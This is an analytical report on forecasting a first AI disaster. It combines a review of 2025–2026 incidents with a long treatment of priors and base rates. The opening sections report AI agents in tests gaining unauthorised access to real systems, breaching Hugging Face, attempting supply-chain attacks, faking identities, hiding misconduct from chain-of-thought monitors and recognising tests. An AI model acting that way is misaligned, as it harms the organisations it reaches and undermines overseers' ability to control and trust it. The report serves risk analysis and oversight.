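- September 2025: Anthropic detected a spying operation in which the attackers had an AI system carry out much of the work. It published its account that November in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with some of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).
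- From April 2026: Anthropic's Claude models, while under test, gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts 6 such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, about 4 in 100,000. In one incident the model reached several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, its malicious code ran on 15 real systems.
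- July 2026: OpenAI's agents, also under test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's own customers' data was not affected.
- 25 to 28 July 2026: AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. It counted 19 actions in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

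Four reports within a year look like a rising hazard partly because people are searching harder for incidents. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". Anthropic then searched its own records and found breaches dating back to April, so anyone who had counted April, May and June 2026 as months without an incident had been wrong. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

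More cases probably remain uncounted. METR, which tests AI models, has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically. Until they do, nobody can tell how much of the increase in reports is due to more incidents happening.

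The rates also vary between tests. AISI's rate of 10 in 122, about 8 percent, is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's (own calculation). AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's models found it through a configuration error. The chance per run therefore depends on the setting as well as the model.

Even within AISI's test, the models differed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44 (own calculation from AISI's totals). If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to overstep and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would do this much worse by chance only about 2 times in 100. But some agents used material that earlier ones had left behind, so the 9 runs are weaker evidence than 9 independent runs would be.

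### Whether the chance per run is falling

To see whether newer models are safer per run, we need to compare successive models on the same test. The best published comparisons are between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour on over 54,000 coding-agent tasks | | about half as many |
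| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| Failed to resist malicious instructions hidden in what it read | 3.77% | 0.21% |

The first comparison comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The second uses OpenAI figures quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security vendor Socket. The rates of failure against hidden instructions are calculated from the success rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These rates fell 18-fold, enough to offset an 18-fold rise in use. Halving serious misbehaviour would offset only a doubling of use.

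Socket points out that Astra did worse in independent tests. In simulations that OpenAI's system card also describes, it tried to attack the maintainers of public software and created fake identities, so the 0 percent in OpenAI's own test doesn't hold in every setting. A model can also become more dangerous while overstepping less often, if it becomes more skilled. If it makes half as many attempts but each is three times as likely to succeed, it completes 50 percent more attacks on average (own calculation).

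Fewer flags might also mean that monitors miss more. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, partly because Astra is less likely to reveal misconduct in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If monitors caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 50 percent of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that serious misbehaviour had fallen by only 10 percent (own calculation). There is no evidence that the share caught falls this much in ordinary work. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors.

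*GPT-6 Astra the system card, alignment and what comes next* rejects the inference from flag counts on mundane tasks to general claims about a model's alignment. OpenAI concedes, in a later revision of the system card, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even if a model completed 54,000 independent tasks without one failure, this would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 18,000 (own calculation), whereas the example above needed a rate of 1 in 10 million to keep the yearly hazard at 1 percent.

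Anthropic's evidence is weaker still, though it suggests improvement. In its three incidents, the oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that these were not controlled comparisons. The chance per run can also rise during training. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of its systems became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

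The chance per run fell from Sol to Astra on OpenAI's own tests, though Astra still overstepped in some settings in the independent simulations. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

### From small incidents to a disaster

Someone who expects the hazard to fall can reply that each incident makes the next one less likely. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of its training and put its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to all tests in which highly capable models use tools. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble, and AISI is tightening its controls on internet access.

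These measures probably lowered the chance of a repeat. But a team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. The people who handled a related security incident in July did not know its significance. The agents regained internet access the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings the company missed or did not act on. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

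Fixes also have to keep up with use. If the number of runs triples every year, developers have to halve the chance per run about 1.6 times a year to hold the hazard steady (own calculation). Pauses reduce exposure, but it returns when work resumes.

Another reply is that tests are more dangerous than ordinary use. AISI and the companies had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions, to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic says that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI tested its models' tendency to break into infrastructure and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is a good reason not to apply AISI's 8 percent to public use. But if the chance per run is 100 times lower and there are 100 times as many runs, the expected number of events is the same. The spying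 operation of 2025 also took place outside any test, with a coding tool that Anthropic offered to customers.

The comparison also depends on whether the models think they are being tested. Anthropic's models mostly thought the real systems were part of an exercise, so they might behave better in a setting they recognise as real, while other models might behave better when they recognise a test. We don't know which effect is larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

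The last reply, and I think the best, is that small incidents need not share a cause with large ones. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. OpenAI, by contrast, calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" about loss of control. Both could be right about their own cases. A forecaster should therefore raise her estimate most for disasters that would also begin with agents entering systems they were not meant to reach. The breaches are much weaker evidence about whether someone will use AI to make a biological weapon, and a forecast of the first disaster has to cover both kinds. How well smaller incidents can test such a forecast depends on how closely their causes match those of the disasters it covers.

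The same failure can have very different consequences. The international report singles out how critical the systems around an AI agent are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. The agents in these incidents reached company servers and public software, which is serious but unlikely to kill 50 people. Companies decide what else to connect agents to, and competition gives companies reasons to relax the limits. If an agent that oversteps once in 100,000 runs is moved from a test server to the controls of a power grid, the hazard rises even though the agent's chance of overstepping hasn't changed.

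## How the starting value and the unit of time decide the answer

Two forecasters who agree about what AI systems can do and what companies connect them to can still give very different chances of a disaster next year. Each has to assume a starting hazard before looking at any record and decide what counts as one trial. When the record is as short as AI's, these two choices can affect the forecast more than the record does.

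### Years or days

After n quiet periods, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the event happens in the next one. A forecaster who has seen one quiet year and counts in years gets 33 percent for the next year. If she counts in days, she has seen 365 quiet periods and gets 50 percent for the next year. The table (own calculation, in percent) shows her forecasts for the coming year.

| Unit | Before any record | After 1 quiet year | After 4 quiet years | After 50 quiet years |
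|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 50 | 33 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Months | 92 | 48 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Days | 99.7 | 50 | 20 | 2.0 |

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains that the unit of time changes the rule's forecast because it changes the starting assumption. In the paper's example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years, and architects want to know the chance of another quiet decade. The chief seismologist treats the decade as one trial and answers 2/3, or 67 percent. Her assistant treats it as ten trials and answers 11/21, or 52 percent. Before either of them looked at the seismograph, she gave a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance and he gave it 1 in 11. Laplace's rule starts every period with a 50 percent chance of an earthquake, whatever the period's length, so dividing a decade into shorter periods raises the assumed chance of at least one earthquake in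 it.

Forecasts based on different units of time disagree most when there is little data, as is usual for a new technology. The disagreement shrinks as the record grows and is negligible after 50 years.

### A rule without a unit

Sevilla and Erdil look for a starting assumption that doesn't depend on the unit of time. They suppose that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ. Switching from years to months divides every rate by 12, but the distribution over rates should look the same afterwards. Only a density proportional to 1/λ has this property. It gives a rate between 0.1 and 1 percent a year the same weight as a rate between 1 and 10 percent.

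This *scale-invariant prior* is not a real probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite. If S events have happened in T years, and S is at least 1, Bayes's theorem turns it into a gamma distribution with a = S and b = T. The chance of no event in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−S).

For a first event, S is zero and the method breaks down. Rates close to zero keep infinite weight, and the formula gives a 100 percent chance that nothing will ever happen. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd and add one imaginary event, which gives:

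chance of no event in the next t years, after T quiet years = 1/(1 + t/T)

They offer two reasons for this formula. Laplace's rule approaches it as the time periods get shorter. A simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory that favours hypotheses with short descriptions, also leads to it if each hypothesis fixes the number k of quiet periods before the first event and gets a weight of about 1/k². Both arguments assume that the event will happen eventually. The formula is the same as Gott's, and 1/k² matches the density for a total lifetime that Gott needed, so Caves's objection also applies here.

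If events have already happened, Sevilla and Erdil recommend keeping the imaginary event. With S recorded events, the exponent is then −(S + 1) if the forecaster fixed the period in advance. It is −S if she started the period at the first recorded event, because a record chosen that way was bound to contain an event.

The imaginary event can change the answer considerably when there are few real ones. Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in the 12 years before the article appeared. The article's worked example uses the 1/λ density alone and gives a 62 percent chance of another within 7.5 years, while the formula it recommends would give 77 percent. With the 14 earthquakes since 1906, the same two methods give 56 and 58 percent. The 77 and 58 percent figures are this report's own calculations. A forecaster of a first AI disaster has no past events, so her answer depends entirely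 on the imaginary one.

Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the period to be forecast. They expect it to do especially badly when we have good reason to expect a long wait but have only just started watching. After four years without an event, the rule gives a 20 percent chance of one in the next year, 71 percent in the next ten years and 93 percent in the next fifty. If companies introduced a new kind of AI system a week ago and it has not yet caused a disaster, the rule gives a 98 percent chance that it will within a year (own calculations).

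Under the rule, the forecaster must also decide when the record began. If she starts in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, the record has about 70 years without the event, and the chance of it happening in the next year is 1.4 percent. If she starts with ChatGPT's release, the record has four such years, and the chance is 20 percent (own calculations). For cases like this, Sevilla and Erdil advise choosing a better-informed starting assumption.

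### Davidson's forecast of AGI

The most developed forecast of this kind is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It estimates when somebody will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The arithmetic is the same as for a disaster, with a year without AGI in place of a year without an accident.

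Davidson asks how likely AGI should seem to someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and has heard each year only how much research and computing power went into AI and that nobody had built AGI. Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years up to 2020, gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast.

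He therefore replaces the fixed 50 percent with a *first-trial probability*, p, the chance of success in the first trial. A second number, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to p. Davidson calls it the number of *virtual successes*, because it works like a count of successes in an imaginary earlier record. The formula is:

effective hazard after n quiet trials = v/(v/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case with p = 1/2 and v = 1. The formula has the same form as the gamma model's a/(b + t), with a = v and b = v/p. The table (own calculation, in percent) compares three starting values, all with v = 1.

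| First-trial probability | Effective hazard at the start | After 70 quiet years | After 1,000 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 1/50 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 1.4 | 0.10 |

Seventy years without AGI reduce the highest estimate by a factor of 36 but the lowest by only a fifth. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far can't by itself justify a very low forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2036 must have thought it extremely hard to build before anyone had tried.

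### Where his inputs come from

Davidson chooses p using *reference classes*, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields reached, with a median time of 75 years, and draws a cautious value of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 from them. He gets about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures. He uses two other classes to set upper limits. If only two past inventions transformed work and society as much as AGI would, p should be below 1/130. If researchers are now pursuing ten such technologies but the expected number to arrive in a decade is below 0.5, p should be below 1/100. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

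He chooses v by asking which revisions to the estimate look reasonable. Suppose p is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With v = 0.1, the estimate drops to 1/600, which he finds far too large a change, since 50 years of failure would not be surprising. With v = 10, even 100 years of failure lower it only to 1/110, which he finds too small a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Sevilla and Erdil think he supports this choice less well than his choice of p, but the choice of v matters little when p is small. With p = 1/300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

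The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count as evidence. Davidson mostly uses 1956, which with p = 1/100 gives a 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 12 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2 percent. A year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a year today, however, so Davidson also tries weighting each year by the growth in technology or the economy. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate rises to 4 or 5 percent.

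Davidson's last input is the *trial definition*. He avoids Laplace's unit problem by choosing p to give a set chance of success over a fixed period, such as 10 percent in the first 20 years. If he then counts trials in months instead of years, there are twelve times as many, but the chance per trial falls to match. Defining trials by research or computing power instead of time does change the answer, because both have grown faster than elapsed time.

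Counting each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research as a trial raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with a typical 4.3 percent for American research, so more trials fit into each year. Counting each 1 percent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI model as a trial instead raises the estimate to about 15 percent.

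### The forecast five years on

Davidson combined these versions, allowed a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8 percent for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20 percent. He also calculated that the 2036 estimate would fall to 4.6 percent if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, which is what happened.

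In the calendar-year version, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls almost entirely because less time remains. With p = 1/300, five more years without AGI lower that chance from 4.2 to 2.9 percent, but they lower the chance of AGI in the next year only from 0.275 to 0.271 percent (own calculation).

Over the same five years, many forecasters moved their dates for AGI earlier, based on what AI systems could do. Davidson deliberately leaves that evidence out. His method updates only on trials that pass without AGI, so if p is fixed, his hazard per trial can only fall. He presents the result as a starting point for people to adjust, and he expected its near-term figures to be too high because the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI.

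Time measured by computing power has also passed much faster than calendar time. GPT-3, the largest model Davidson considered, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. California's threshold of 10^26 is over 300 times as high. In orders of magnitude, that increase is more than half the growth that Davidson's middle scenario allowed for the 16 years to 2036 (own calculation).

### Whether there was a first trial

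The first trial is hard to identify. Nobody in 1957 made an attempt at AGI with a 1 in 300 chance of success, and the true chance that year was surely far lower. The first trial is even harder to identify for a disaster, where it might be the first computer program, the first release of a chatbot or the first agent with access to a power station.

The name "first-trial probability" also misleads readers. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, gives his best guess for this probability as 4 percent, but that figure is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, using calendar years as trials. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would make that chance about 15 percent (own calculation).

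Most of the difficulty disappears if we interpret p by the chance of success it implies over a longer period. With v = 1 and p = 1/300, the chance of success is 25 percent within a century and 50 percent within 299 years. We can compare these chances with the history of other projects, even if the first year was not special.

Davidson points out that, if v is 1 for both, someone who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures now states the same hazard as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none, and both will revise it in the same way. A forecaster of AI disasters therefore doesn't need to decide when the danger began. She can instead estimate the hazard for next year and how many further quiet years would make her halve it. That number of years equals v divided by the hazard, so with a hazard of 2 percent, v = 1 means 50 years and v = 0.5 means 25 (own calculation).

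The formula can't describe a hazard that starts near zero and rises. Davidson tests the effect of such a hazard with models in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs. He keeps the chance of success in the first century at 25 percent, so only the timing changes. The yearly hazard starts very low, climbs, and later declines slowly. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one breakthrough to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because probability moves from the early years to later ones.

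That reassuring result depends on not knowing how many breakthroughs are still missing. In an appendix, Davidson uses Laplace's p = 1/2 for each breakthrough and assumes we know that three independent ones are still missing after 64 years. The chance of completing all three by 2036 is then 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent if only one is missing. A disaster can also require things that are still missing, such as skills that AI systems lack or access that nobody has given them.

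### When use is the clock

A forecaster who counts agent runs instead of years gets a different answer to whether the hazard falls at all. Suppose every run has the same unknown chance of causing the first disaster, and she describes that chance by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, where b is now a number of runs. After E quiet runs, her effective hazard per run is a/(b + E). If the total number of runs grows at a continuous rate g, the world adds g × E runs a year, so (own derivation):

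hazard per year = g × E × a/(b + E) = a × g × E/(b + E)

While E is much smaller than b, the yearly hazard grows almost in proportion to use. Once E is much larger than b, the fraction E/(b + E) is close to 1, and the yearly hazard settles at a × g. Each year without the event still lowers her estimate for a single run, but the extra runs offset this, so the yearly hazard does not fall.

In the next table (own calculation), the total number of runs triples every year. Both forecasters start with a hazard of 1 in 10 million per run. The confident one has a = 1 and b = 10 million, while the unsure one has a = 0.1 and b = 1 million.

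| Quiet runs so far | Confident: hazard per run | Confident: chance of an event in the next year | Unsure: chance of an event in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 900,000 | 1 in 11 million | 14% | 6.4% |
| 8.1 million | 1 in 18 million | 47% | 9.7% |
| 72.9 million | 1 in 83 million | 64% | 10.3% |

The confident forecaster cuts her estimate of the chance per run by a factor of eight, yet her estimate for the coming year rises from 2 to 64 percent. Her yearly figure approaches 67 percent, while the unsure forecaster's approaches 10.4 percent. Ord's result for exponentially growing danger is the case with a = 1.

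The yearly chance starts falling again as soon as growth in the number of runs slows. Suppose the confident forecaster has seen 219 million quiet runs and the number of runs per year then stays at its latest level. Her chance of a first event in each of the next three years is 39, 28 and 22 percent, if all earlier years were quiet (own calculation). The yearly chance can also fall if the true chance per run falls, a possibility the derivation excludes.

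Davidson found the same behaviour when he tried counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial. If the number of researchers grew exponentially, even a thousand years of failure would leave the next year's chance of AGI as high as before. He thought this was unreasonable, so he counted percentage increases in research effort as trials instead. Steady growth then produces the same number of trials every year, and the yearly hazard falls.

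His reason for this comes from the economics of research. Later discoveries tend to need more effort, so each 1 percent increase in total research produces roughly the same percentage of progress. Accidents don't obviously work this way. A percentage clock implies that going from 100 runs to 200 is as dangerous as going from one million to two million, which is hard to believe if any run could cause the accident. A percentage clock is more plausible for an accident that needs a new capability. A forecaster who says the danger of AI falls with each quiet year should therefore say which clock she is using.

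### Starting values from past catastrophes

Starting values can also come from past catastrophes. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 percent a year. For events that killed at least 10 percent, the rate is about 0.2 percent a year.

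These rates cover every cause, and all 11 events were epidemics, wars or famines. Steinhardt observes that people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so newness alone is no reason to go far above the historical rate. We should look at what a technology has in common with the things that did kill millions. He thinks AI has a good deal in common with them, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly, coordinate and perhaps seek power. These similarities are a reason to attribute some of the danger to AI, but they don't determine how much. If AI added a tenth to the historical rate, the starting value for a catastrophe of this size would be 0.2 percent a year (own calculation).

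The historical rate is uncertain. The recorded number of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that people simply recorded more of them. Since about 1960 there have been very few.

The rates are also of little use for forecasting smaller disasters. Among the largest events, one that kills ten times as many people is about ten times as rare. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* reports that this pattern breaks down below 1 percent of the population. Extending the pattern to an event that kills 0.1 percent would give a yearly chance of 20 percent, but the recorded rate is 8 percent. One percent of today's population is about 80 million people, so the pattern gives no reliable estimate for an accident with 50 deaths.

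Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for a much worse event, human extinction caused by AGI. The table gives his weighted averages for four of them, in percent. Some are chances over fifty years, and others are per invention or per product.

| Reference class | What he measures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7 | 0.5 | Biological causes may differ from those involving AGI |
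| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9 | 2.8 | Which inventions count is a matter of opinion |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3 | 0.06 | A faulty car is unlike an AGI with the wrong goals |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005 | 0.0004 | Most of these threats have no aims of their own |

Estimates from the species class and the known-threats class differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Even within the species class, the two ways of averaging give estimates that differ by a factor of 13. Depending on how he combines his classes, Freitas-Groff gets a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

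The choice of unit also matters for the class of threatening inventions. No such invention has caused extinction, so he uses the formula above with p = 1/2 and v = 1/2. His highest figure, 6.3 percent, corresponds to about seven trials without extinction, and his lowest, 0.6 percent, to about eighty (own calculation). He counts both broad categories of invention and individual inventions as trials, and a longer list of trials lowers the estimated risk even though the history is the same.

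Critics call this approach "reference-class tennis" because each side can choose the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the approach at least shows which comparison a person's forecast depends on. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 6 is probably thinking of the effect of humans on other animals.

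That defence of the method is fair, but it doesn't narrow the range, and waiting will hardly narrow it either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction over the next fifty years at 1 in 6 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. If humanity survives those fifty years, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.2 (own calculation).

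## How to represent a hazard nobody knows

A forecaster who finds chances of both 1 in 6 and 1 in 10,000 believable could pick a number in between, spread her belief over the whole range, or decline to give a single number. These choices can lead to the same forecast for next year but very different dates for a first event.

### Spreading belief over orders of magnitude

Suppose she is sure only that the underlying hazard is constant and lies between 0.01 and 10 percent a year. Under a *uniform* prior, equally wide stretches are equally likely, so hazards above 1 percent get about 90 percent of the weight. Under a *log-uniform* prior, each tenfold stretch (0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1, and 1 to 10 percent) gets a third of the weight. The log-uniform prior is Sevilla and Erdil's 1/λ density with both ends cut off, which makes its total weight finite. The table (own calculation, in percent) compares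 the two priors.

| | Uniform | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Average hazard at the start | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Chance of an event within 50 years | 80 | 32 |
| The same chance if the average hazard stayed fixed | 92 | 51 |
| Effective hazard after 50 quiet years | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The third row is too high for the same reason as in the three-hazard example. Using the median instead of the mean doesn't help. The log-uniform median is 0.32 percent a year, and holding it fixed for 50 years gives a chance of only 15 percent.

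The correct method is to calculate the probability of survival under each possible hazard and then average those probabilities. No constant hazard can reproduce the result at every horizon. Matching the log-uniform forecast requires a constant hazard of 1.2 percent a year over the next 10 years but 0.5 percent a year over the next 100 (own calculations).

This mistake is easy to make with published estimates. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a forum post by Ismam, uses the probabilities in Ord's *The Precipice* to model a world that moves between safe and ruined states at fixed rates. A reader objected that Ord's figures already include his uncertainty about the rates, so treating them as known rates overstates how fast the risk builds up if no catastrophe has happened so far.

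The weakness of a log-uniform prior is that the forecast depends on the smallest hazard the forecaster will consider. If she lowers that limit from 0.01 to 0.0001 percent, the chance of an event within 50 years falls from 32 to 19 percent, while the forecast from a uniform prior barely changes (own calculation). titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that someone guessing the size of Tanzania can at least rule out a microstate, but the probability of a catastrophe has no such natural limit. A forecaster who spreads her belief over orders of magnitude therefore has to justify the lower limit she chooses.

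### Bates and the misleading mean

Bates, a health economist, focuses on this kind of spread in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest on the future of AI. He tries to estimate the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, assuming somebody builds AGI. Following the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, he divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen. One step is that safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. Another is that an unsafe system gains enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

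Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 percent. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six answers. About half of these forecasts were below 3 percent. He presents their geometric mean (the 5,000th root of their product), about 1.6 percent, as his best estimate.

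The low forecasts are common because each forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give a product of about 1 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent doesn't raise it. Bates is right that the average hides how common these low forecasts are. If the respondents' answers represent the possible worlds, most of those worlds are fairly safe, but in about 5 percent of them the risk is 50 percent or more. He sensibly concludes that we should spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in, for instance by studying whether people could contain a system that tried to take power.

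But the chance of a catastrophe is the plain average of the artificial forecasts, not 1.6 percent. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent in one possible world and 50 percent in another, and the two worlds are equally likely. The chance of catastrophe is then 25 percent, although the geometric mean is 2.2 percent (own calculation). In Bates's simulation, the plain average must be 18.7 percent, apart from sampling noise, because he draws the six answers independently and the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. Accounting for the uncertainty therefore leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Bates partly concedes this when he says that one could dispute whether 1.6 percent gives fair betting odds.

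Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, yet we would have an even chance of seeing none. That average misleads because it is a number of civilisations, and the question is how likely it is that any exist. But Bates averages chances of catastrophe, so his average is the overall chance of catastrophe.

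A hazard over many periods is more like the number of civilisations. A few very dangerous worlds can raise the average cumulative hazard without limit, but each world can have only one first event. The warning about means therefore applies better to a forecast of dates than to Bates's one-off question, which assumes that only one AGI matters. If people instead build ten in succession, all with the same unknown risk, equally likely to be 0.1 or 50 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 50 percent. Projecting the mean risk of 25 percent over the ten gives 94 percent, and projecting the geometric mean gives 20 percent (own calculations).

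Bates also admits that his method is fragile if the answers are correlated. Suppose there are two steps, and half the respondents answer 90 percent to both while the rest answer 10 percent to both. Mixing the answers at random gives an average risk of 25 percent, but keeping each person's answers together gives 41 percent (own calculation). People who worry more about one step probably worry more about the others, so even 18.7 percent may be too low as a summary of what the respondents believe. When he asked them directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2 percent.

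### A share of worlds where the event never happens

None of the priors so far gives any weight to a hazard of exactly zero. Medical statisticians often need such a weight, because some patients recover for good and will never relapse. Their *cure models* divide patients into a cured share, π, and a remainder who still face a hazard h. For a first event, π is the forecaster's initial probability that it never happens:

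survival probability after n periods = π + (1 − π) × (1 − h)ⁿ

Suppose a forecaster puts 40 percent on "never" and otherwise expects a constant hazard of 5 percent a year. Her effective hazard starts at 0.6 × 5, or 3 percent. After 20 years without the event, the 60 percent has shrunk to 0.6 × 0.95²⁰, or 21.5 percent, while the 40 percent is unchanged. The two now total 61.5 percent, so the updated probability of "never" is 40/61.5, or 65 percent, and the effective hazard is 35 percent of 5, or about 1.7 percent. The table (own calculation, in percent) continues the example.

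| Quiet years so far | Probability of "never" | Effective hazard for the next year | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3.0 | 100 |
| 20 | 65 | 1.7 | 62 |
| 50 | 90 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.04 | 40 |

The chance of an event within 50 years is 55 percent. A forecaster who started at 3 percent a year and held it constant would say 78 percent (own calculation).

In a medical trial, researchers can estimate the share of patients who are cured because the proportion without a relapse falls for some years and then levels off. A forecaster of a first AI event has only one world to observe, so she has no such curve. Twenty years without the event multiply the odds of "never" against a hazard of 5 percent a year by 2.8, but against a hazard of 0.1 percent a year by only 1.02 (own calculation). She can't distinguish "never" from "very rarely" using this record, so she has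 to divide the probability between them by judgement. That division hardly affects a forecast to 2050, but it determines her forecast for the next ten thousand years.

### Haldane's correction to Laplace

As Broad noticed, Laplace's rule gives a probability of zero that an event will never happen. The Victorian mathematician Augustus De Morgan had already seen that this was odd. If 100 cases out of 1,100 have all turned out the same way, the rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the other 1,000 all doing so too. He regarded such probabilities as minimums that other knowledge could raise. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wrote that the rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

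The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, and Jeffreys published a version for finite populations a year later. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, reconstruct Haldane's argument, which other writers had largely forgotten. To apply Haldane's remedy to a first event, the forecaster assigns a probability of one half to the event never happening and spreads the other half evenly over all hazards from 0 to 1.

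If "never" is true, n quiet periods are certain. If it is false, their average chance is 1/(n + 1), as in Laplace's derivation. The record therefore favours "never" by n + 1 to one, and since the two started level:

probability of "never" after n quiet periods = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The remaining probability is 1/(n + 2). Within that remainder, Laplace's rule still holds, so the event has a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next period. Multiplying the two gives:

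effective hazard after n quiet periods = 1/(n + 2)²

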